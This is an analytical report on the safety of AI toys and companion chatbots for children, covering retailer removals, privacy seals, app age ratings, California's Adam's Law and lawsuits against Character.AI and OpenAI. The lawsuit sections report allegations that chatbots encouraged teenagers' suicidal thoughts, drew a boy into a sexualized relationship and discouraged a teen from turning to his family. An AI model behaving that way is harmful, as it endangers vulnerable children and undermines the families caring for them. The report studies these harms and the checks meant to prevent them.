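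On November 23 more than 155 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys that children under 16 were likely to use until independent tests showed the toys were safe. Their letter objected to withdrawing toys "one at a time after harm is found." Amazon first replied that sellers had to obey the law. Nine days later it was removing AI toys from unapproved brands and requiring new brands to get approval before listing anything.

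Amazon may have a stake in safety that a small brand lacks. Suppose it earns $15 from the sale of a $99 bear and expects to earn $1,500 from the same family over the next ten years. It should not sell the bear if the chance that the bear will drive the family away is more than 1 percent. The importer that made the bear has no such relationship with the family and may not expect to be in business in ten years.

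Few parents would stop buying diapers and batteries from Amazon because an AI toy bear said something shocking. The 2007 recalls suggest that families who distrust one product don't readily distrust everything else the company sells. Amazon may have worried more about politicians and newspapers than about losing customers. AI toys are also a tiny part of its business, so it lost little revenue by dropping them. A retailer might be much slower to drop a product that earned a large share of its Christmas profits.

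Walmart's record is another reason for caution. The company told *Newsweek* that it has controls to block AI or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements, yet the Pixie-Paw was in its online store until NBC contacted the company.

### What Amazon's approval might change

Amazon requires approval only for products whose defects could threaten someone's health or safety, and depending on the product it may ask for more liability insurance, outside testing or repeated tests, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). For AI toys, it requires content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete a child's data. Brands must also get parental consent where the law requires it, according to Constantin's *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*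 (2026).

Approval could make a brand's name harder to replace. Suppose getting approved costs $30,000, and Amazon withdraws approval from a vendor whose toy fails. The vendor would then have to pay $30,000 to sell the same bear under a new name. But if it sells 5,000 bears a season and saves $20 on each by being careless, it gains $100,000, so it could afford a new approval every year. To prevent this, Amazon would have to find out who was behind each new name and refuse to let them back in.

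Almost every AI toy has some kind of content filter, including the panda and the bunny that failed PIRG's tests, so having a filter does not show that a toy is safe. Amazon has described its rules but has not explained how long a test conversation must last, what counts as a failure or whether a brand must repeat the test after changing its model. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that the process should be transparent and that experts on child development should help design it.

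Sellers may also avoid the rules by changing a toy's description. AI companions for adults remained on Amazon. Daily Voice reports that many listings the coalition found had promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Franz said a few AI toys had already gotten past the rules.

eBay had not acted when Amazon did, but by December 4 it too was removing AI toys. Its task may be harder, because many of its sellers are individuals reselling things they own. A parent who wants to get rid of a talking bear may describe it simply as a bear.

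California's coming ban makes it hard to judge how much of this the publicity achieved. Amazon would have had to stop selling most of these toys to Californians on January 1 anyway, and New York's ban follows in February. One rule for the whole country may also be simpler than a different rule for each state. But the governor of California signed SB 867 in September, and Amazon did not remove the toys until December, during the Christmas season and just after the tests and the letter. It also removed them in Canada, where neither state's law applies. The publicity probably determined when Amazon acted, and the bans may have made it easier to give up the sales.

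Families still use the toys they already own. The coalition asked both retailers to warn buyers and offer refunds, but Amazon's statements to reporters were about what brands must do to sell on its site. A bear bought in October still sends a child's words to the same server, and its maker now has fewer future sales to lose by letting the filters fail.

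## Whether certificates and ratings carry reliable information

A seal of approval on the box could spare parents from testing a toy, reading its transcripts and following news about its maker. Parents can rely on the seal only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones, and if the certifier loses something when it passes a bad product.

### When a seal is good news

Suppose 400 companies of equal size sell AI toys, and half of them are careful. A certifier passes 95 percent of careful applicants and 60 percent of careless ones. If every company applies, 190 careful companies and 120 careless ones get the seal. A parent who picks at random among toys with the seal then has a 61 percent chance of getting one from a careful company, compared with 50 percent among all toys.

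If only half of the careful companies apply but all of the careless ones do, 95 careful companies and the same 120 careless ones get the seal. Only 44 percent of sealed toys then come from careful companies, and a parent would do better to choose a toy without the seal.

| Who applies | Careless applicants who pass | Careful makers among sealed toys | Careful makers among unsealed toys |
|---|---|---|---|
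| Everyone | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Half of the careful companies, all of the careless ones | 60% | 44% | 57% |
| Half of the careful companies, all of the careless ones | 10% | 83% | 37% |

As the last row shows, a strict test can make up for low participation among careful companies. With the lenient test, at least 64 percent of careful companies would have to apply before the seal indicated that a company was more likely than average to be careful.

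A careful company might skip certification because it dislikes the fee or thinks its reputation is already good enough. Something similar happened in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades partly to show that they didn't need them.

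A seal can also inform parents without making toys safer. In the earlier "lemons" example, a careful toy was worth $80 to a parent and a careless one $45, and being careful cost the company $20 a toy. If all 400 companies apply for the lenient seal, parents will pay about $66 for a toy that has it and $49 for one that doesn't. Becoming careful raises a company's chance of passing from 60 to 95 percent, which raises the price it can expect by only about $6 a toy, so the company is better off staying careless. If the certifier passed only 10 percent of careless applicants, becoming careful would raise the expected price by about $25 a toy, which is more than the $20 it costs.

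However, a certifier loses fees when it refuses applicants. Suppose it charges each company $5,000 a year, and a scandal over one client would drive away 20 others, costing it $100,000. Refusing a careless applicant then pays only if the chance of such a scandal is above 5 percent a year.

### Websites with a privacy seal

TRUSTe was the best-known privacy certifier of the early internet, and Microsoft and eBay both displayed its seal. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than other sites. An earlier version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), gives the counts for about half a million popular sites.

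Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software gave a different email address to each web form it found and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed programs from the sites on isolated virtual computers and checked for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. The gap remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email forms.

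Most sites with the seal were therefore trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more closely, had a better record. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though so few failures could be due to chance. The stricter seal had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed to new ones.

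TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's numbers, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still certify a worse group than average if sites with bad practices are especially likely to apply.

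TRUSTe's rules also didn't cover everything that SiteAdvisor measured. They set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow the rules and still send its users large amounts of junk mail. The comparison is therefore a little unfair as a test of TRUSTe's own work, but fairer as a test of what visitors learned from the seal, since Edelman argued that people took it as a general sign of good conduct.

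TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. It revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 on led it to require any change from a member. It also told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

Edelman suggested that a worthless seal can survive if people learn slowly, although it should eventually stop attracting buyers. TRUSTe started with well-regarded companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies gave it. None of the 28 sites it certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 on its full list in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the older members by their later behavior.

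In 2014 the FTC charged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, which was less than $200 for each missed check and about as much as 25 of its most expensive certificates brought in each year. The order, which the FTC made final in March 2015, also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

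A second case involved children's sites. TRUSTe ran a safe harbor program, one of the private schemes the FTC approves to vouch for compliance with COPPA. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement* (2017) reports New York's allegation that TRUSTe failed to check properly whether its customers' children's sites ran other companies' tracking software. The state said TRUSTe left most or all of the children's pages out of its scans for 32 customers.

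### Certified apps for children

Companies have a reason to join a safe harbor program even if no parent notices the seal, because members face a more lenient process before the FTC takes formal action. That protection is most useful to companies whose practices might get them into trouble, so careless companies could be especially keen to join.

In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Reyes and colleagues checked whether certified apps treated children's data better. They ran 5,855 free children's apps on Android phones while software tapped the screens at random for about ten minutes, and recorded what each app sent over the internet. About 57 percent of the apps appeared to violate COPPA. Most apps that sent personal information had at least one version that did so before anyone touched the screen, when no parent could have given consent.

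Safe harbor programs had certified 237 of the apps. The table covers the five programs with more than a handful of them.

| Apps | Number tested | Sent location or contact details | Sent some data without standard encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children's apps | 5,855 | 4.8% | 40% |
| Certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit | 66 | 1.5% | 38% |
| Certified by the Entertainment Software Rating Board | 43 | 2.3% | 28% |
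| Certified by kidSAFE | 42 | 9.5% | 14% |
| Certified by PRIVO | 57 | 12.3% | 40% |
| Certified by TRUSTe | 24 | 41.7% | 46% |

Of the certified apps, 10.1 percent sent location or contact details, about twice the rate for all apps. Much of the difference came from 24 apps certified by TRUSTe, which only seven companies had made. Without them, the rate would have been 6.6 percent. Also, 33 percent of certified apps sent identifying codes to advertising and analytics services whose terms banned using them in children's apps, compared with 19 percent of all apps. Certified apps did somewhat better on encryption.

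These results don't prove that any program made its members worse. Certified apps may have had more features than others, and so more ways to leak data. Some transfers may have been legal under exceptions to COPPA that the software couldn't recognize. But a parent who relied on certification in general would have gained little or nothing. A parent who wanted to rely on the better programs would have struggled to find out which apps they covered, because only two of the seven programs published lists, so Reyes and colleagues had to search the web for seals and privacy policies.

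Oversight has tightened since then. In 2021 the FTC dropped a program run by Aristotle from its approved list after FTC staff questioned how well the program monitored its members. In 2025 the agency changed the COPPA rule to require programs to publish their membership lists. Parents can therefore check more easily whether a seal is genuine, but the lists don't show how thoroughly a program tests its members.

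### Age ratings and privacy labels in app stores

An app's age rating affects more families than any seal, because a parent can set a phone to block everything above a chosen age. Independent committees rate films and many video games, while app ratings often depend on what developers report about their own products, as *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via ChatGPT to Protect Children from Age-Inappropriate Apps* (2024) explains. Apple has developers fill in a questionnaire and uses its own rating scheme. Developers on Google Play also answer questions, and an international rating coalition turns their answers into a rating. Denipitiyage (2026) warns in *QwenSafe* that lesser-known developers may not describe their content honestly.

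Two child safety groups reviewed 800 apps in 24 hours at the end of 2024 and found about 200 that Apple's store rated for children 12 and under despite unsuitable content, according to Movieguide's *Are the ‘Safe’ Apps Your Child Uses Actually ‘Inapproriate’ for Them?* Their examples included 25 apps that let children chat with strangers, 9to5Mac reports. Unless the groups chose the apps at random, the one-quarter share can't be generalized to the whole store. But the review shows that people can find misrated apps quickly, which reflects badly on Apple because it says it checks the ratings.

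PPC Land's *Deepsee* (2026) reports that the ad quality firm Deepsee.io collected the age ratings of 4,346 companion apps in July 2026 and found that 60 percent had ratings that made them available to minors. More than 1,000 had Apple's lowest rating, 4+, including one called ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend. Few parents who block apps rated above 4+ would expect their children to still have access to a virtual girlfriend. Deepsee judged the apps mainly from their store listings, however, so some could be tamer than their names suggest.

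Comparing an app's ratings on Google Play and Apple's App Store gives better evidence, because the product is the same. Of the 306 apps that Deepsee found in both stores, 106 had a rating open to minors on Google Play and a 17+ rating on Apple's. Only four differed in the other direction. Character.AI, for example, was rated "Teen" on Google Play and 17+ on Apple's. Some of this disagreement reflects different rating scales, so it doesn't prove that a developer lied. But a family that switches from an iPhone to an Android phone can still lose a protection without changing any setting. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found similar inconsistencies in 2022.

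Ratings also change. Deepsee found 252 companion apps that had changed rating on Apple's store, 132 of them to a younger age. Fifty-seven had dropped from 17+ to 4+. Some of these products may have become milder, but developers also gain customers when a rating falls. Apple and Google take a share of what many apps earn, so a strict rating can cost the stores money too.

Apple's age ratings seem more reliable for popular companion apps. Apps rated 17+ made up 49 percent of the companion apps Deepsee found in Apple's App Store but received 81 percent of the user reviews and scores. A parent who blocks 17+ apps on an iPhone will therefore block most of the popular companion apps but miss many obscure ones.

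In July 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple how it checks developers' answers to its age-rating questionnaire, how many employees work on the ratings, and why YouTube's rating had fallen from 17+ to 12+ (Ossoff, 2026, *Letter to Apple re app age limits*). The change made YouTube available to children whose parents had relied on the 17+ block. Apple has expanded the questionnaire since 2025 and now asks about social media features. More questions can catch honest oversights, but developers can still answer them falsely.

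Privacy labels, which list the data an app collects, have the same weakness. In 2023 Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular apps on Google Play with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80 percent of them. Unlike Reyes and colleagues, Mozilla didn't record what the apps actually sent, so an app whose label matched its policy could still have been misleading.

### Why restaurant grades worked better

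In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) uses the change to study what happens when buyers can suddenly see quality.

A study of restaurant hygiene grade cards used the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had to display the cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by 1 percent for those with a C. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them.

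Higher restaurant inspection scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie argued that kitchens had become cleaner, because hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Many cities later cited that figure when they introduced their own grades.

The 20 percent figure is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used many more years of data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grade cards appeared. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. The paper also applied the original method to neighboring counties that hadn't introduced grades and found the same apparent benefit.

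Jin and Leslie replied that illness had still fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of the south. They suggested the cards might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grading in one county could have had such a large and immediate effect across the region.

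Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result is still good evidence that customers respond to a clear grade. The scores are harder to interpret without the illness result, which was the main reason to think inspectors hadn't just become more generous. By 2003, 83 percent of the county's restaurants had an A, up from 58 percent when the program began, according to the Transparency Policy Project. New York City began posting grades in 2010, and Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports better health results there. But Ho and colleagues cite earlier work finding that New York's inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

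Even with those doubts, customers in Los Angeles got better information than TRUSTe's users did. The county inspected every restaurant, so no owner, careless or careful, could opt out of being graded. Its inspectors worked for the government and arrived unannounced two or three times a year. An owner could pay $161 for an extra inspection, but the fee didn't guarantee a better grade. Customers saw the grade at the door, when they could still eat somewhere else.

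An AI toy could have a grade on its box, but inspecting it would be much harder than inspecting a restaurant. An inspector can see a dirty kitchen during a visit, but a toy may give an alarming reply only once in a thousand conversations, and it may run on a different model the next month. The county also needed about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003 to keep its grades current.

### Two verdicts on the same company's toys

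Curio uses kidSAFE, a safe harbor program, to vouch for how it handles children's data. Yet its plush toy Grem was one of the three toys on which Common Sense Media based its "unacceptable" rating of AI toys in January 2026. A parent could easily conclude that either kidSAFE or Common Sense Media was wrong.

COPPA certification and Common Sense Media's assessment cover different things. Certification concerns whether a company tells parents what it collects from a child, gets their consent, protects the recordings and lets parents delete them. A toy can meet these requirements and still encourage a child to treat it as a best friend. Common Sense Media asked whether the toys were good for children, and it objected most to features that build attachment, which COPPA doesn't regulate.

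Common Sense Media's separate ratings make the difference clearer. It rated AI toys "unacceptable" on six of its eight principles, including children's safety and support for human connection. On the responsible use of data, the principle closest to COPPA, it rated the risk "high," one step better than "unacceptable." That is still a poor rating, but a company can obey the law and collect more data than a reviewer thinks it should.

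Companies can avoid a seal by not applying for it, but they could not avoid this rating that way, because Common Sense Media chose three toys that were popular at the time. But it published one rating for the whole category, so a parent can use it to decide whether to buy an AI toy at all, but not to choose between Grem and Miko 3. A company that improved its toy would gain nothing from the rating until the next review, and perhaps not even then if the category still failed.

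The rating also depends on a judgment about what childhood should be like. In Common Sense Media's survey, 22 percent of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, while 56 percent said they didn't. Parents in the first group might reasonably disagree with the verdict on attachment and still want to know that more than a quarter of the toys' answers were unsuitable. They are unlikely to learn this at home. Only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate, and 33 percent weren't sure. The 4 percent is a share of parents and the testers' figure is a share of answers, so the two can't be compared directly.

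Age labels on the toys can also mislead parents. Common Sense Media found that some toys labeled for ages 13 and up were cuddly and colorful and appeared in advertisements with children aged 3 to 8.

BSI has called for clear standards for AI toys. A shared standard could specify how long a test conversation should last and what counts as a failure, so that two laboratories testing the same toy would reach similar results. It would also make it harder for a certifier to attract clients with easier rules. BSI would earn money from such a system. But a standard alone wouldn't stop a certifier from applying the rules loosely to a paying client, as TRUSTe did when it skipped its annual checks.

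### Risk assessments and audits under Adam's Law

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, sets up a system of checks for companion platforms. The governor signed it on September 10, 2026, the same day as the ban on AI toys. The law covers free accounts as well as paid ones, so it could protect children whose parents never bought anything.

From July 1, 2027, a company that allows users under 18 on its platform must assess the risks to them before it releases a new chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance," which would probably include switching to a different language model. The company must summarize its tests for each kind of harm the law covers, such as physical harm and severe psychological harm. If it used only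 public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds.

An independent auditor must later check whether the company has followed the law. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later, and another must follow every two years. A company also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows to be more dangerous for children. The company therefore has an incentive to find no added risk, because that saves it the cost and delay of an audit.

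Companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companion start-ups, though not the largest AI companies. It would also cover the small importer from the earlier examples. If California's toy ban lapses on January 1, 2031, the importer could sell its bear for a year without an audit, although it would still have to assess the risks.

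Under Adam's Law, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The law contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. If it doesn't, the company may not make payment depend on the result or hire an auditor with a financial stake in it, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would supply its own.

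Even with a ban on paying for a good result, auditors can still hope to be hired again. An auditor that charges $200,000 every two years can expect $1 million over a decade from a satisfied client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Adam's Law uses neither random assignment nor a central fund.

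| Document | Who writes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The platform | The platform and its auditor; the law doesn't require publication |
| Child safety policy | The platform | Anyone |
| Full audit report | The auditor | The platform, and the attorney general on request for cause |
| Summary of the audit for the state | The platform | The attorney general |
| High-level summary of the audit | The platform | Anyone |

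Both documents that a parent can see come from the company, and the law requires only a "high-level" account in each. The attorney general can compare the company's summary with the full report only after requesting the report, and must keep it confidential. GovBuddy's summary of the law mentions an annual public report on the audits, but the signed text doesn't require one.

The law also doesn't require a company to publish how often its chatbot failed a test. One company's chatbot might give unsuitable answers in 1 of every 100 test conversations and another's in 1 of every 10,000, yet both companies could truthfully report in their summaries that an auditor had found their safeguards in place. A parent couldn't tell from those summaries which chatbot was safer.

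The audits may still make chatbots safer, because a company that expects an inspection may fix faults beforehand, and prosecutors can sue if it breaks the law. The system resembles restaurant inspection in Los Angeles before 1998, when inspectors enforced a minimum standard but customers couldn't reward a restaurant for exceeding it.

The legislature kept the reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. Publishing every detail could also show users which questions get past a chatbot's guardrails. But the state could keep the questions secret and still require every platform to take the same test and publish its score.

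## Whether the threat of lawsuits reaches the sellers

Prosecutors can sue a company that breaks Adam's Law, and in some cases families can too. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no parent reads an audit summary. That reason is stronger when the company expects to pay for more of the harm.

### How large the seller's share must be

Suppose a seller in the earlier safety model also expects to pay a share *L* of any harm its toy does, and parents ignore possible damages when they buy. The seller then stops adding safety where

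50*s* = 40 × (care weight × perceived share + *L*).

Safety is efficient when the part in parentheses equals 1. With a care weight of 1 and a perceived share of 0.25, *L* must be 0.75.

| *L* | Safety level | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | $1 | $32 | $33 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | $1.44 | $30.40 | $31.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | $4 | $24 | $28 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | $9 | $16 | $25 |
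| 0.75 | 0.8 | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| 1 | 1 | $25 | $0 | $25 |

Courts can do a lot of good even if they make sellers pay for only part of the harm. An *L* of 0.25 recovers $5 of the $9 that the market loses without liability, and an *L* of 0.5 recovers $8. These figures leave out the cost of the lawsuits.

No parent pays for safety on free companion platforms, so *L* would have to be 1 if children can't judge safety themselves. Lawsuits therefore matter more for these platforms than for toys.

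### What reduces the share

Suppose families notice half of the harm a product does, sue over a fifth of what they notice, and recover half of the losses they sue over. *L* is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, which barely changes what the seller does.

Even parents who look for the cause of a child's trouble may miss it. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against a companion platform after her son's suicide. According to her complaint, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized it, the boy's therapist blamed social media, not knowing that he was using a chatbot app.

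A family that suspects a chatbot harmed their child must still prove it. Self-harm usually has several causes, so the company can blame one other than the chatbot. The conversations are the best evidence, but they may no longer exist. Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days, so a family that becomes suspicious after a year would find only the last three months. Parents who delete recordings to protect a child's privacy also destroy evidence.

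Adam's Law will deal with part of this problem from July 2027. Platforms must keep for at least three years any records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, according to the text in GovBuddy. The duty begins only when a platform has alerted a parent to a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, so it doesn't help a family whose child slowly became dependent.

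Many companies' terms also require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration and argued that it owed at most $100. The company denied claiming such a limit. The split between purchaser and user can help families avoid arbitration. In 2021 a federal appeals court refused to send children's claims over Alexa's recordings to arbitration because only their parents had accepted Amazon's terms. The court applied one state's law, so judges elsewhere could decide differently.

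A family can win a lawsuit and still not collect the full amount from the seller. A California judgment is worth little against a toymaker in China with no property in the United States, and the small importer from the earlier examples could pay only $200,000 of a $5 million loss. The family could then seek payment from the model's supplier or the marketplace, but each may blame the others.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

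In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February at age 14. She alleged that the app's design had drawn him into a sexualized relationship with a chatbot and worsened his suicidal thoughts. According to the complaint, Sewell himself upgraded to the $9.99-a-month version, so he was both purchaser and user.

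The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge let almost all of it continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would allow the claims, so the judge made no finding about why Sewell died.

The case depended largely on whether the app was a product. Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The court held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims came from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She could therefore bring claims over its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and its characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. If other courts follow this reasoning, the family of a child with a talking bear would have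 a stronger claim over a missing filter than over a particular sentence the bear said. The two are hard to separate, though, because the purpose of a filter is to stop particular sentences.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. The court let the companies raise their users' rights but was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage."

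The judge also allowed claims against Google as a possible component maker. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the chatbot's design and provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. A Google spokesperson disagreed strongly and denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it," according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

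This part of the ruling may not extend to most suppliers of models for toys. The judge contrasted Google's tailored services with those that Twitter offers to everyone, and a supplier that sells access to any developer with a credit card looks more like Twitter. The claim that Google had aided Character Technologies also required actual knowledge of wrongdoing. A supplier that never asks what a developer is building may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that asks and then helps, even though a safety rule should encourage suppliers to ask.

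Failure-to-warn claims have a similar weakness. The court noted that they fail if the plaintiff already knew of the danger. As parents learn about the risks of chatbots from news coverage, companies may find it easier to defeat these claims.

### The settlements and the bankruptcy

A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other families settled too, in cases from Colorado, New York and Texas as well as Florida (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The final dismissal came only in October (Jones,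 *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

The settlements paid families without a trial, so they produced no finding that the chatbots had caused any of the harm. The parties also kept the amounts private, which weakens the settlements as a warning because other companies can't use them to estimate what they would have to pay.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's court filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), also cites "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Lawsuits therefore contributed to the failure, but the company might have failed without them.

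Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows how little may be left for families who sue late. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and hired back its founders. In December 2026 it accepted a bid of over $32 million for its platform and another of $20 million from Disney for a license and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two bids total about 2 percent of the Google deal. The company is asking the court to approve a sale "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). If the court agrees, families with earlier claims would generally have to share the sale money with other creditors and couldn't pursue the buyer.

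Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale and counted 2.1 million minors' accounts in the company's data, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The company has since said it won't transfer under-18 accounts or their data. Jones objects that models trained on the children's conversations may still retain traces of them. The court was due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8.

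### Raine v. OpenAI and the states' cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and replied that he had broken its usage rules and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Adam's Law is named after him. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes his death as following "coaching by ChatGPT," but that is the family's allegation. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

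More families have since sued. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

States can sue over practices that no family has noticed. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that Character.AI failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, and that it used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model while hiding the fact. A bankruptcy filing generally halts private lawsuits against a company. A state can still enforce its consumer laws, but it can't simply collect a money judgment while the bankruptcy continues.

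On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately but with the same lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their accusations resemble those that states had made against Meta. In August, a federal judge approved Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states over social media's harms to young people (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The settlement is more than 300 times what the bidders offered for Character.AI's assets, and the threat of a large payment matters much more to a company that could pay it.

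### What the companies changed, and why then

| Date | Pressure | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | No public lawsuit yet | Character.AI's app store rating rises from its earlier 12+ |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces new protections for minors and a pop-up with a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
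| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue, and the FTC questions seven chatbot companies | OpenAI announces and launches parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | California passes a chatbot law, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 |

Lawsuits best explain the smaller changes. Character.AI announced its October 2024 protections as news of Garcia's suit broke, and OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, though both companies had probably begun some of this work earlier. The suits also brought bad publicity, so the timing can't show whether the companies were responding to that or to the risk of paying damages.

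Pressure from regulators and legislators explains Character.AI's biggest change better than the lawsuits do. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by November 25. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won the right to proceed with her case, but only 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after two senators introduced their bill. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had a reason not to mention the lawsuits while it was still defending against them, and their growing cost may have made the decision easier.

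The change also shows that a company can know how to remove a risk long before it does so. Blocking open-ended chat for users who said they were minors required no new technology in 2025, although detecting minors who lie about their age is harder.

### The right to sue in Adam's Law

A California law, SB 243, already lets people injured by certain chatbot violations recover the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law gives families a narrower right to sue from July 2027. It applies if a child suffers actual harm because a platform lacked required protections, such as a crisis protocol, parental settings or reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or expressing romantic interest in a child.

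These new claims carry no $1,000 minimum award. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress." An April 2026 version would also have allowed punitive damages, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), but the signed text doesn't list them. Punitive damages could have made up for some of the harm that families never notice. If only one harmed family in four sues successfully, a company pays for all the harm it causes only if that family recovers four times its loss.

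Prosecutors can partly fill this gap by seeking up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 20,000 children could cost a platform up to $100 million, even if few of their parents suspected a problem. Prosecutors can also sue over a missing risk assessment or the sale of a child's data, neither of which the new right for families covers.

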